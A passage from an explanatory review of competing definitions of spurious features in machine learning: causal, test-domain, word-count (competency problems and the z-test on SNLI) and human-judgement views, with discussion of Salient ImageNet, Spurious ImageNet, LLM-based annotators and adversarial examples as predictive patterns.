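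Early experiments with text gave the idea modest support. *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2020) treated the words people had marked as reasons for a label as stand-ins for causal features. Replacing the other words with noise lowered accuracy on familiar data by about 10% and raised it on out-of-distribution data by 1.5%. In another comparison, the same treatment lowered accuracy on both, by 6.2% on familiar data and by 2.3% to 5.5% on out-of-distribution data. The paper also suggests that models use non-causal features partly because, when causal features are measured with error, ordinary training compensates by giving weight to the others.

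### Punctuation and negation

A yes-or-no test of causation treats every cause alike, but some causes of a label settle very little on their own. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, therefore score a feature by two probabilities, which they borrow from Pearl's work on causation:

- The *probability of necessity* concerns examples that contain the feature and have a given label. It is the chance that the label would change if one replaced the feature with something else that fits.
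- The *probability of sufficiency* concerns examples that lack the feature and have a different label. It is the chance that adding the feature would produce the given label.

They define a feature's spuriousness as one minus its probability of sufficiency. By this measure, almost every feature of language is spurious to some degree, since context can nearly always change its effect, and they admit that the definition may be too strict. They mainly want to separate two kinds of feature that both have low sufficiency. The name of a film's director has low necessity too, because it is irrelevant to whether a review is favourable. Negation has high necessity, because no reader can tell whether "the differential will … grow" contradicts an earlier sentence without knowing whether the gap contains "not".

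This example comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. In MNLI, a standard dataset for the task, negation words are common in contradictions, and pairs that share many words are often entailments. Joshi and colleagues estimated necessity by having a language model replace the feature and then labelling the results themselves. Their estimates were 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for shared words and 0 for punctuation, but these are rough because they come from a random sample of only 20 examples.

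How to test a model's reliance on a feature depends on whether the feature is irrelevant or necessary to the label. A tester can change an irrelevant feature and expect the same answer, but changing a necessary one often changes the right answer too. The tester then has to keep the feature and vary the context, which introduces other difficulties. Joshi and colleagues tested RoBERTa-large on pairs that shared most or all of their words but were not entailments. It got 93.6% right on pairs from MNLI, but only 56.2% on pairs from HANS, a set built to expose reliance on shared words. HANS also requires an understanding of passives and of words like "probably" that MNLI rarely tests, so reliance on shared words can't explain all of the low score.

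They next trained models on data in which the feature no longer predicted the label. They used a double exclamation mark as an irrelevant feature, and models trained only on examples with it did about equally well on examples without it. Models trained only on pairs with many shared words did badly on pairs with few, especially on entailments. We would expect this if the two groups require different skills. For example, recognizing that living in northern Canada entails living somewhere cold requires some knowledge of Canada.

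Removing features from the model's internal representation gave a similar contrast. Removing information about shared words sharply reduced accuracy on the hardest pairs, while removing information about the punctuation barely changed it. Joshi and colleagues also conclude that irrelevant features become harder to recover from a model after training designed to reduce reliance on them, while necessary ones do not. Their figures only partly support the claim about irrelevant features. On their measure of how easily the exclamation marks could be recovered, ordinary training scored 47.6. Two of the four methods for reducing reliance lowered this to 10.2 and 14.7, but the other two left it at 42.9 and 48.5.

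Joshi and colleagues seem to disagree with Veitch and colleagues about negation in MNLI, largely because they imagine different interventions. Joshi and colleagues imagine deleting "not" from a finished sentence, which can change the correct label. Veitch and colleagues treated negation as a *Z* to which the model should be invariant, and greatly improved accuracy on the worst combination of label and negation. In their causal diagram, the annotator already has the label and chooses how to express it. Changing *Z* then means that the annotator would have written the contradiction some other way, perhaps "the differential will shrink", so the correct label stays the same. Whether a model should be invariant to negation therefore depends on which causal story we assume for the same dataset.

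### Stable cues and causes that change

Non-causal cues don't always break down in new domains, so the causal view and the test-domain view can disagree in practice. Moonlight doesn't cause tides, but the moon will keep the two correlated for the foreseeable future. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that predicts skin cancer from two causes and two symptoms. One symptom looks different in a population with another skin tone, but the other may not. If the second symptom looks the same, a model that uses it is as stable as one restricted to causes, and more accurate.

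Nastl and Hardt tested whether causal features give an advantage in 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. They used published research and advice from a medical practitioner to pick out the features that almost certainly influence the label. For diabetes, these included education and past smoking, while high blood pressure was classified as an effect. They trained about 42,000 models. On every task, the models that used all the features were the most accurate, up to statistical error, both in the domains they were trained on and in a new one. In seven tasks, the causal features were so weak that models using only them mostly gave the most common answer. Five tasks had features that were clearly effects of the label, and adding these to the causal features improved accuracy in the new domain in all five.

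Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, reply that Nastl and Hardt's study did not test the theory under its own assumptions. In the three tasks where causal features lost by the widest margin, many of those features had a relation to the label that changed a lot between domains, while many of the other features had a stable one. Machlanski and colleagues infer that Nastl and Hardt either misclassified the features or missed some hidden common cause. That may be right, and Nastl and Hardt say that their results count against the assumptions, not the theorem. But if we always take instability as evidence that a feature was not properly causal, no dataset could show that causal features are unstable.

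Machlanski and colleagues also construct a case in which the causal feature wins. They generate the label *y* from a causal feature *x* and a set of features **r** that they call non-causal:

$$y = ax + s\,\mathbf{b}^{\top}\mathbf{r} + \text{noise}$$

In training, *s* is 1. If *s* stays at 1 in testing, the model with all the features does better, but if *s* becomes −1, the model with only *x* does better. This reversal works like the one for colour when *q* was 0.1. But it is odd evidence for the causal view, because **r** appears in the equation that produces *y*. If we read that equation as a causal mechanism, **r** is a cause of *y* whose effect has changed sign.

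The same cause can have different effects in different domains. Nastl and Hardt mention that smaller classes may have improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but did so much less in California, and they cite the philosopher Nancy Cartwright's argument that causal regularities are often narrower than people suppose. In one of their own tasks, predicting whether a pupil will answer a question correctly, accuracy in the new domain sometimes rose when they left out the skill being tested, although it is plainly a cause. A word's effect on the label can also change when its meaning changes. "Sick" is a complaint in a hotel review and may be praise in a skateboard review. Eisenstein counts such changes of meaning among the more extreme kinds of shift, so they are a smaller worry than a change in who likes pizza, but they show that a causal feature can also fail in a new domain.

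Someone who holds the causal view can answer that "spurious" does not mean "unreliable". Moonlight is then a spurious but reliable predictor of the tides, and "sick" is a genuine cause whose effect depends on the audience. This position is consistent, but it weakens the link between calling a feature spurious and telling a developer not to use it. To decide whether to use a feature, the developer must still ask how large a shift to expect. For linear models, Kostin and colleagues prove that large shifts make causal knowledge more useful, by widening the gaps in error between the candidate models. If two candidates differ in error by Δ on the new population, a developer needs on the order of 1/Δ labelled examples from it to exploit the better one reliably, whatever algorithm they use.

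The view requires a causal model, and ordinary training data rarely supply one. A correlation between storks and births could arise because storks bring babies, because babies attract storks, or because economic development affects both. Schölkopf and colleagues note that all three causal diagrams are compatible with the same observations. Having more variables narrows the choice, but Perry, von Kügelgen and Schölkopf (2022) explain in *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis* that i.i.d. data still leave a whole class of diagrams open unless one adds restrictive assumptions. When Nastl and Hardt ran a standard algorithm for finding causes on 14 of their tasks, it selected any in only four. For unemployment, it selected the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year, which is more plausibly a result of being unemployed.

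Photographs and X-rays are harder still, because they consist of pixels, not a list of variables that could be causes. An experiment could settle many of these questions, but a training set records what has already happened, and Bell and Wang point out that nobody can intervene on it. The causal knowledge has to come from elsewhere, usually from someone who knows how the data arose. People who hold the view can accept all this and still deny that spuriousness varies with the test domain. Pneumonia does not move the metal token in either Indiana or New York, although it may be impossible to learn this from X-rays alone.

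## The view that every single-word cue in language is spurious

In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) propose a standard for spuriousness that requires only word counts from a dataset, not a causal model of language, which is hard to come by. They argue that in a task that requires understanding language, no single word should give any information about the label. Any word that predicts the label by itself is therefore spurious, whether it is "amazing" or "pizza".

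They call such a task a competency problem. Let $x_i=1$ mean that a text contains word *i*. With two labels, a competency problem satisfies

$$p(y=1\mid x_i=1)=\tfrac12\quad\text{for every word } i$$

On this view, when a task has three labels, each has a probability of one third given any single word. Combinations of words must still determine the label, or nobody could do the task.

The standard exists because meaning depends on how words combine. "Amazing" can appear in a negative review, negated or used sarcastically, and a competent speaker would not judge a review by that word alone. Gardner and colleagues accept that most movie reviews containing "amazing" are favourable, and that a developer who only wants to classify reviews should use the word. But they think the correlation reflects how often reviewers use the word in each way. The correlation is "a red herring" for someone who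 wants to know whether a machine understands how language expresses sentiment.

In the terms of the test-domain view, Gardner and colleagues have named a test domain, an ideal body of text in which no word favours any label. It resembles the ideal distribution that Zhou and colleagues used, except that nobody has to list the spurious variables first, because every word counts as one. Gardner and colleagues treat each word as a single feature, a choice they admit is somewhat arbitrary. Eisenstein points out that in some languages one word can express complex relations that English would spread over several words.

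### Rejected examples and the z-test

Real datasets break the rule, and Gardner and colleagues model how this happens. Imagine a person who draws examples from the ideal distribution. Whenever an example contains "amazing" and has a negative label, the person rejects it with probability *r* and draws again. Suppose 200 of the drawn examples contain "amazing", half of them positive. All 100 positive examples survive, along with 100(1 − *r*) of the negative ones, so the share of positive labels among the survivors is

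$$p(y=1\mid x_i=1)=\frac{100}{100+100(1-r)}=\frac{1}{2-r}$$

With *r* = 0, this share is one half, as in the ideal distribution. With *r* = 0.5, 50 negative examples remain alongside the 100 positive ones, and the share rises to two thirds. The number of examples cancels out, so collecting more data in the same way won't bring the share to one half. Gardner and colleagues don't claim that dataset builders think like this, only that the results look similar.

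To detect such a bias, they compare the observed share with the share that the ideal distribution would give. If a word occurs *n* times and a fraction $\hat p$ of those occurrences have a given label, then

$$z=\frac{\hat p-p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

where $p_0$ is one half for two labels and one third for three. A large *z* means that chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference. When *r* = 0.5 and there are two labels, $\hat p$ is about 2/3 and *z* comes to about √*n*/3, which is 1 for a word that occurs 9 times and 10 for a word that occurs 900 times. The same bias therefore makes more words fail the test as a dataset grows. When Gardner and colleagues repeated their main analysis on about a quarter of the data, far fewer words failed.

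### "Nobody", "sleeping" and "to"

The main analysis used SNLI, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, which has about 550,000 training pairs. Its creators showed paid workers a photograph's caption and asked them to write three more, one definitely true, one possibly true and one definitely false (Proebsting and Poliak, 2025, *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*). These became the examples of entailment, neutrality and contradiction.

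Gardner and colleagues tested about 28,000 words, using a strict threshold because there were so many tests. By the formula, a word that occurs 100 times fails if one label accounts for more than about 57% of its occurrences, while a word that occurs 10,000 times fails above about 36%. Very many words failed. "Nobody" is an extreme case. Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023), in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, count 2,368 training pairs with that word labelled as contradictions and only 13 with any other label. "Sleeping" and "cat" also indicate contradiction, and "outdoors" indicates entailment. But the two words with the highest *z* for the neutral label were "for" and "to", which are only slightly associated with it but occur very often. Earlier methods ranked words by the strength of the association and would have missed them.

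Many of these correlations come from how the workers wrote the captions. Photographs tend to show people doing things, so an easy way to write a false caption is to describe the people as asleep. Language models do much the same. Proebsting and Poliak gave several of them the workers' instructions, and GPT-4 produced the phrase "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times, mostly in captions that were supposed to be false. They then trained classifiers that saw the new caption but not the original. The classifiers were right 86% to 96% of the time on captions from three language models and 72% of the time on SNLI, where guessing would score about a third.

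A correlation in the data may not affect a model trained on it, so Gardner and colleagues also measured trained models' confidence. Each input paired a one-word sentence with an empty one. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest *z* and the 50 with the lowest. On SNLI, the high-*z* words raised the model's probability for the associated label by 14.7 percentage points more than the low-*z* words for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. On RTE, a dataset about a hundred times smaller, the difference for entailment was 2.2 points. They caution that one-word inputs are unnatural and may not show how a model treats the same words in a sentence.

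Serrano and colleagues avoided that problem by using ordinary test pairs. They selected SNLI pairs containing at least one of the roughly 150 words most associated with a label, then compared accuracy on pairs with the word's usual label to accuracy on the rest. All three models they trained did better on pairs with the usual label, and the probability of gaps at least this large arising by chance was below 10⁻²². This is strong evidence of a difference but does not show how large it is. Some of the difference may arise because pairs with unusual labels are harder or of lower quality, a possibility that Serrano and colleagues raise about the training data.

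### Pizza and sushi

So single words do predict labels, and models pick this up. Eisenstein disputes that all these correlations deserve the same name, and uses a miniature language to explain why. Every sentence names a food, continues with a phrase like "is" or "isn't", and ends with an adjective. The label is the sentiment. A grammar generates the sentences at random, beginning with a joint choice of food and sentiment:

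| | Positive | Negative |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pizza | (1 + α)/4 | (1 − α)/4 |
| Sushi | (1 − α)/4 | (1 + α)/4 |

The number α measures how much more reviewers like pizza than sushi. A fraction (1 + α)/2 of the sentences about pizza are positive, which is 80% if α is 0.6. The word "pizza" therefore predicts the label but does not affect it, since "the sushi is delicious" is as favourable as "the pizza is delicious".

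In this grammar, the reviewer then picks one of two phrases to express the sentiment. A positive reviewer writes "is delicious" with probability β₊ and "isn't disappointing" otherwise. A negative reviewer writes "is disappointing" with probability β₋ and "isn't delicious" otherwise. If both probabilities are one half, the four phrases are equally common, and "delicious" and "isn't" each appear in as many negative reviews as positive ones. Neither word alone predicts the sentiment, yet replacing "delicious" with "disappointing", or "isn't" with "is", reverses it. Both words therefore pass the test of Gardner and colleagues, even though the label is not counterfactually invariant to them.

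People don't usually praise a pizza by denying that it is disappointing. Suppose more realistically that β₊ is 0.9 and β₋ is 0.8, and keep α at 0.6:

| Word | Share of its sentences that are positive | Predicts nothing only if | Does changing it change the label? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "pizza" | 80% | α = 0 | no |
| "isn't" | 33% | β₊ = β₋ | yes |
| "delicious" | 82% | β₊ = 1 − β₋ | yes |

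By the standard of Gardner and colleagues, all three words are spurious. Eisenstein wants to remove only the first correlation. "Delicious" predicts praise even though nobody rejected any reviews, because the people in this example seldom use negation. Eisenstein therefore thinks that Gardner and colleagues put too much down to annotators' biases. (They do mention word frequencies in the source material, but they model these as rejection too.)

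All three words become uninformative only if α is zero and both other probabilities are one half, which means half of all sentences contain a negation. A larger grammar would add more such conditions, so ordinary text will almost never meet them, and no user will ever encounter the ideal test domain.

Eisenstein still finds the count useful. In this language, a word can be spurious in the causal sense only if it predicts the label, so the test can identify words that might be spurious. To rule some of them out, one needs to know which words ought to affect the label. Eisenstein concludes that there is "no meaningful definition of spuriousness or robustness" without such knowledge of the subject.

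The causal view doesn't solve everything either, because it treats "isn't" and "delicious" alike. Researchers first became alarmed about inference datasets because negation predicted contradiction, but Joshi and colleagues count negation among the features on which the correct label really depends. Singling out negation requires another principle. Eisenstein tentatively suggests that, across many tasks, each feature should directly inform only a few labels.

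### How far to balance a dataset

If all single-word correlations were spurious, the obvious remedy would be to balance the dataset until none remained, perhaps by dropping examples. *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2022) describes one such procedure, z-filtering, which builds a new dataset in batches, checks after each batch which features predict a label, and leaves out further examples that contain those features.

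Another way is to edit examples slightly and label them again. Gardner and colleagues prove that if edits rarely touch any particular word, the correlations disappear from the edited texts when half of the edits change the label. If every edit changes the label, the correlations reverse, so if two thirds of the texts containing a word were positive before editing, one third are positive afterward. In a set of yes-or-no reading questions, close to half of the edits changed the label, and almost no correlated words remained. In a set of movie reviews, nearly every edit changed the label, and the correlations in the edited texts were about as strong as in the originals.

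Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that balancing single words is not enough. They give a training set of four phrases:

| Phrase | Sentiment |
| --- | --- |
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

Every word appears once with each label, so the set is balanced. A model can still get all four phrases right by memorising the pairs of words, and it will then misread "not very good" as praise because it contains "very good". Context can reverse the meaning of a pair as well as a single word, so by the reasoning of Gardner and colleagues the pairs should be spurious too. But each phrase is only two words long, so balancing the pairs would mean labelling every phrase positive as often as negative, which leaves nothing to learn. The same happens in any dataset if every combination of words is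 balanced, up to the length of the longest text. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate amount of balancing would remove all the spurious correlations and keep enough of the useful ones.

*Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans* (2024) also notes that the *z*-test covers only individual features, and instead trains simple classifiers on single words and word pairs together. Experiments by Serrano and colleagues suggest that this limitation matters. They weighted SNLI examples to even out the labels for 3,866 words at once. The average distance between a word's label shares and one third fell from 0.057 to 0.040, but for 200 randomly chosen pairs of adjacent words, the average distance from the overall label shares rose from 0.059 to 0.122. Models trained on the reweighted data still did better on pairs with the usual labels, though the evidence was weaker than before.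 On QNLI, however, a dataset of questions and possible answers, the models had shown only slight bias to begin with, and the test no longer found clear evidence of any after reweighting.

Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that complete balance is desirable. Readers rarely have the full context, so they assume whatever is usually true. In 2022, someone who asked for the name of the US president expected to hear "Joe Biden", though the right answer would have been different in a conversation about 2019 or about the television series *The West Wing*. People are usually happy to receive a gift, although some gifts disappoint. A model trained on data that balanced out such regularities would have no default to use when context is missing. Schwartz and Stanovsky make an exception for social stereotypes, which they want models to unlearn.

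They propose instead to teach models more about the contexts that reverse a meaning, and to let models decline to answer. They gave a sentiment classifier the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought", which doesn't reveal whether the writer enjoyed the film. The classifier called it positive with 99.99% confidence, and three methods for interpreting its answer each ranked "great" or "surprise" among the three most influential words. They acknowledge that one sentence can't show how common such errors are. Gardner and colleagues worry about this kind of error, but here the model lacked a way to decline to answer.

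### The assumption in the formula

The *z*-test shows whether a word and a label occur together more often than expected under $p_0$, but the researcher has to choose $p_0$. Gardner and colleagues set it to one half or one third because they assume that words are uninformative in the ideal distribution. Someone who thought that "amazing" should go with praise nine times in ten could set it to 0.9, and the same counts might then not be unusual.

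Gardner and colleagues make an exception of this sort themselves. They also apply the test to deciding whether a prepositional phrase belongs to the verb, as in "We ate spaghetti with forks", or to the noun, as in "We ate spaghetti with meatballs". They treat the verb and preposition together as one feature, and the combination of "have" and "of" almost perfectly predicts that the phrase belongs to the noun. They say in a footnote that this is not an artifact, because "of" attaches to "have" only in archaic or idiosyncratic constructions. That judgement is reasonable, but it comes from knowing English, and the test would have flagged the combination anyway.

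The assumption is easier to accept for some tasks than for others. Serrano and colleagues, two of whom also worked on *Competency Problems*, rely on it only for natural language inference and duplicate-question detection, where they consider it relatively uncontroversial. Both tasks concern the relation between two texts, and a single word in one of them shouldn't reveal that relation. Even in these tasks, some words are borderline, such as "favorite", which predicts the neutral label in SNLI. Serrano and colleagues expect this because a photograph seldom shows what anyone's favourite thing is.

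For sentiment, other researchers have drawn the opposite conclusion from similar counts. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) look for patterns that correlate with a label. They then edit each pattern out of some examples, without changing the correct answer, and check whether a trained model's prediction changes. In MNLI, the odds of contradiction were ten times as high when the first sentence contained "always" or "every" and the second contained "never" or "no", but neither of the two models they tested relied on this pattern. In two sets of movie reviews, they found strong correlations for sentiment words but no reliance on any of the 13 features they could check. They regard this as the right result, because sentiment words are "what the task measures". But the editing test is weak evidence here, because an edit that has to preserve the sentiment will probably replace one word of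 praise with another, and a model that simply looked for words of praise would give the same answer as before.

Gardner and colleagues' argument is strongest when applied to test sets. If the word "amazing" is enough to get the right answer, a right answer is poor evidence that a model understood the sentence, even if the word is a good cue for sorting reviews. They are less definite about training, and write that balanced data are needed to evaluate systems and "(presumably) to train them".

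## The view that people decide which features count

Gardner and colleagues excused the combination of "have" and "of" because they knew English. A fourth view makes this kind of human knowledge the standard for what counts as spurious. It has a relevance version, on which a feature is spurious if it has nothing to do with the task as people understand it, and a human-likeness version, on which a feature is spurious if a person doing the task would not use it. Bell and Wang's survey included both among its categories.

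The metal token on an X-ray is spurious under both versions, but they can classify other features differently. For example, water is not part of a duck, so it is irrelevant to recognising ducks, yet a birdwatcher who sees a distant shape on a lake will sensibly take the water into account.

The best argument for the view is that a supervised task starts with somebody's intention. Developers usually know what answer they want for a given input, but Bell and Wang note that it is practically impossible to spell out how to get from the input to the answer. So developers collect labelled examples, and the labels are only a sample of what they intended. For example, labelling a photograph "cow" doesn't record that it would still show a cow if the grass were sand. Anyone who understands the task can add that without a second dataset or a causal diagram.

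### Annotators on ImageNet

The largest attempts to collect such judgments use ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with about 1,300 training images in each. *Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) defines core features as those that are always part of the object's definition, and spurious features as those that are likely to occur with the object but are not part of it.

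They could not ask people about everything a network might use, so they used a network to select candidate features. They chose one trained to resist small deliberate changes to its input, because single units in such networks often respond to things people can recognise. For each of 232 classes, they took the five units that contributed most to predicting the class, which gave 1,160 features to judge.

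The judges were workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. For each feature, they saw the five images that activated it most, heatmaps with the responsible region in red, and copies altered to amplify whatever the feature responded to. They also saw the name and definition of the class, links to Wikipedia and three sample photographs. They had to say whether the red region lay on the main object, on a separate object or on the background, and explain why. Five workers judged each feature, and it counted as spurious if most of them said the region was not on the main object.

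By this test, 160 of the 1,160 features were spurious, and 93 of the 232 classes had at least one. In three classes ("space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt") all five features were spurious.

The workers' answers depended on how the question was worded. At first, Singla and Feizi described a spurious feature as one that could be removed without changing the label, and workers marked a dog's limbs as spurious because a dog is still recognisable without them. The final version asked about parts of the object, and its instructions explained, for example, that a tree branch is not part of a bird. The workers therefore judged only whether a region lay on the object or outside it. The researchers, not the workers, decided that a model should not rely on anything outside the object.

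To measure how much classifiers relied on these features, Singla and Feizi added random noise to the marked regions of 65 training images per feature. A standard network recognised drakes (male ducks) 95.4% of the time. Noise on spurious regions such as the water lowered this by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise on core regions such as the bird's head lowered it by at most 4.6. Drakes were an extreme case, but across all the classes, four standard networks lost about as much accuracy from noise on spurious regions as from noise on core ones. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) extended the dataset to all 1,000 classes and tested 42 models. Transformers, a newer type of network, were more sensitive to the spurious regions than convolutional networks were.

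In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) object that noise doesn't reveal whether a cue alone can mislead a model. They admit that spurious features are hard to define properly and that people use context too. They therefore look for *harmful* spurious features, which are enough to make a classifier report an object that isn't there.

Their annotator was a machine-learning researcher, who looked at ten candidate features for each of the 1,000 classes. Besides training images and heatmaps, the annotator saw a picture that the team had generated by starting from plain grey and changing the pixels to activate the feature. A feature counted as spurious if it met three conditions:

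- the generated picture showed mainly something other than the object;
- the five training images that activated the feature most all contained that thing;
- the heatmaps mostly missed the object.

The work took about 13 hours and produced 337 features. A second annotator checked them and rejected 15, which left 322 features in 233 classes.

The team then searched a collection of nine million photographs for ones that showed the feature without the object. Classifiers labeled bird feeders as hummingbirds, graffiti as freight cars, and eucalyptus leaves as koalas. They even labeled some photographs of bees on a feeder "hummingbird", although "bee" was one of the available labels.

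For a benchmark called Spurious ImageNet, Neuhaus and colleagues collected 75 such photographs for each of 100 features. They measured how well a classifier's score for the class separated these photographs from real test images of the class. Three large networks trained only on the usual 1,000 ImageNet classes had average AUCs between 0.80 and 0.88, where 1 is perfect. Networks first trained on a larger ImageNet, with about 21,000 classes, scored between 0.89 and 0.92. The benchmark can't measure how common such errors are in ordinary use, because the team kept only photographs that at least two of four classifiers got wrong.

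### Language models in place of annotators

More recently, several teams have given the annotators' job to language models, or to vision-language models, which take images as well as text. In *SpurLens*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to list things that commonly appear in pictures of an object, then to filter out parts of the object itself, such as a laptop's screen. An object detector ranked photographs by how clearly each remaining thing appeared in them, and the team compared a model's answers on the highest- and lowest-ranked photographs. When the most influential cue for each object was missing, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on one dataset fell from 88.0% to 67.6%.

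Hosseini and colleagues describe the method as needing no human supervision, but they did have people check the detector. In at least 90% of cases, these people agreed with it about whether a cue was present, but this doesn't show that the cue is spurious. Other language models suggested much the same cues as GPT-4, so the suggestions are consistent, though models that learned from similar text could share mistakes. The rule about parts of the object resembles the one in *Salient ImageNet*, and Feizi worked on both projects.

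Other systems use the models' verdicts differently:

- Ravuru and Srivastava have a language model read unlabelled examples and suggest patterns that recur but are "not logically necessary" for the task.
- *SPELUNKA* (2026) combines image captions with a language model to find unexpected associations in vision-language models without anyone inspecting the images.
- In *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026), a vision-language model compares an image with an altered copy and calls the change task-relevant or spurious. Copies with a spurious change keep their old label, and the classifier then trains on them, so a wrong verdict would become part of the classifier.
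- *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models* (2025) leaves the standard to people, who write specifications for each class. A vision-language model only turns these into corrections for individual images.

Unless people write the specifications, the judgment in these systems comes from the researchers who word the prompts and the many people whose text and captions trained the models. These people may know little about the task. That probably matters less for laptops, where most people would give the same answers, than for chest X-rays.

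### The tench and the angler

The relevance version takes the list of labels for granted. Bell and Wang illustrate this with a photograph of an angler posing with a catch, from ImageNet's class "tench", a freshwater fish. ImageNet's 1,000 labels include "scuba diver" and "sturgeon" but not "angler" or "person", so only the pixels of the fish count as relevant. If someone added "angler" to the list, the person would become a core feature without any change to the photograph.

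The larger ImageNet, for example, has classes for bird feeders and eucalyptus, so a feeder that is a spurious feature of hummingbirds under the short label list is the core feature of its own class under the long one. Defenders can reply that choosing the labels is part of deciding what the task is. That is a good reply when a developer has chosen the labels for a purpose, but many developers reuse a benchmark and its labels.

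Even with the labels fixed, whether a feature counts as spurious can depend on whether we judge it by relevance or by human-likeness. The workers placed every feature for "space bar" outside the object, presumably on the keys around it. But a person would also use those keys to recognize a space bar, which by itself is just a strip of plastic.

People may also disagree with one another, but the ImageNet studies provide little evidence of how often. The second annotator in the study by Neuhaus and colleagues rejected only 4% of the features, but did not look for any that the first had missed. *Salient ImageNet* uses the majority vote of five workers, so a three-to-two split counts the same as a unanimous vote.

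The choice of procedure seems to matter more. According to Neuhaus and colleagues, the earlier approach found 630 spurious features in 357 classes across all of ImageNet, about twice as many as their own approach found, but missed the bird feeders and the graffiti. The two teams used different networks, chose candidates differently and set different conditions, so neither total tells us how many spurious features ImageNet contains.

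The human-likeness version has a further problem because it needs an account of how people see. Bell and Wang cite a 2010 review by Joseph Henrich and colleagues, which found that most psychological research draws its participants from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. Some of the main findings about visual perception differed substantially when researchers repeated the studies elsewhere. These differences count against treating one group's way of seeing as the human way, for instance when researchers criticise a network for relying on texture because people rely on shape. They don't show that people in different cultures would disagree about whether a branch is part of a bird.

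### Patterns that people cannot see

Some features predict the label well although no person could use them. The evidence comes from adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a network give a wrong answer. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that these alterations exploit real patterns in the data. Researchers had previously regarded adversarial examples mostly as flaws in the networks.

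Suppose there are two labels, *y* = +1 and *y* = −1. A feature *f*, which assigns a number to each image *x*, is useful if it correlates with the label. It is robustly useful if it still does so after the worst permitted change *δ* to each image:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,]\ge\rho>0 \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0$$

The patterns in question are useful but not robustly useful. To show that they exist, Ilyas and colleagues built training sets that look mislabelled. They might take a photograph of a dog, change it imperceptibly until a standard network called it a cat, and then label it "cat". They trained new networks on thousands of such images and tested them on ordinary photographs with the correct labels:

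| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (ten classes) | Accuracy on a reduced ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Originals | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with new labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with each class always given the same new label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most convincing. If all the dogs carry the label "cat", a network that relied entirely on visible features would call real dogs cats and do worse than guessing. The trained network's accuracy must therefore come from patterns that people cannot see, and these patterns also hold in new photographs. They are spurious under the human-likeness version but not under the test-domain standard, at least while the test images come from the same source and nobody tampers with them.

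Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, accepts the experiments but argues that a useful pattern may still be an artefact. A lens flare in a photograph is good evidence of where a light source is, although its appearance depends as much on the lens as on the light. But a pattern isn't necessarily an artefact just because people can't see it. Some birds have an extra type of colour receptor and can see contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dull to us.

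Buckner thinks that what counts as an artefact depends on the purpose. Lens flares usually spoil a shot, but the director J. J. Abrams wanted them in *Star Trek*. Buckner recommends investigating a pattern by finding out which design choices produce it, checking whether different methods detect it, and testing whether intervening on it has any effect.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, ran something close to the check across methods. They trained networks on images containing only the visible or only the invisible features, both with labels and with three methods that don't use labels. They then measured the accuracy of a simple classifier using what each network had learned, as a share of the accuracy it reached with natural images. For a small version of ImageNet, the invisible features scored 0.645 when the network learned from labels, but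 only 0.074 with one of the methods without labels, where visible features scored 0.775. Li and colleagues conclude that the invisible features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. That may be too strong, since a pattern that predicts the label still does so even if a method that never sees labels fails to learn it.

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments with mislabelled images and got similar results, but also found adversarial examples that do not depend on predictive patterns. These exploit flaws in one particular network and do not fool others trained the same way. The attacked network returned to the original label for 86% of these images after ordinary changes such as flipping or cropping, compared with 4.5% of typical adversarial examples. The original claim therefore holds for many adversarial examples, but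 not all.

A pattern that people cannot see can also be a shortcut. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied the faint traces that cameras and image files leave in pixels. These can correlate with what a picture shows. For example, photographs of football have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land. They trained networks on copies of ImageNet in which the type of file compression correlated with the class to varying degrees. When the correlation was strong, accuracy rose on test images compressed in the same way and fell on the original ones. An annotator could not have identified this shortcut by looking at the pictures. Singla and Feizi similarly warn that their own method may miss signals that have no particular location in the image, such as a person's gender.

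### What annotators know

A ban on features that people would not use makes least sense where the aim is to do better than people. Bell and Wang point to the many papers that claim superhuman performance in medical diagnosis. A model limited to the features doctors use could still weigh the evidence more consistently, but it could never find a sign of disease that doctors had overlooked. Buckner speculates that AlphaFold, DeepMind's model for predicting how proteins fold, may owe its success to patterns too complex for people to grasp. At its first competition, it outperformed the best existing models on 40 of 43 test proteins. Researchers can check its predictions against measured structures without recognising the patterns.

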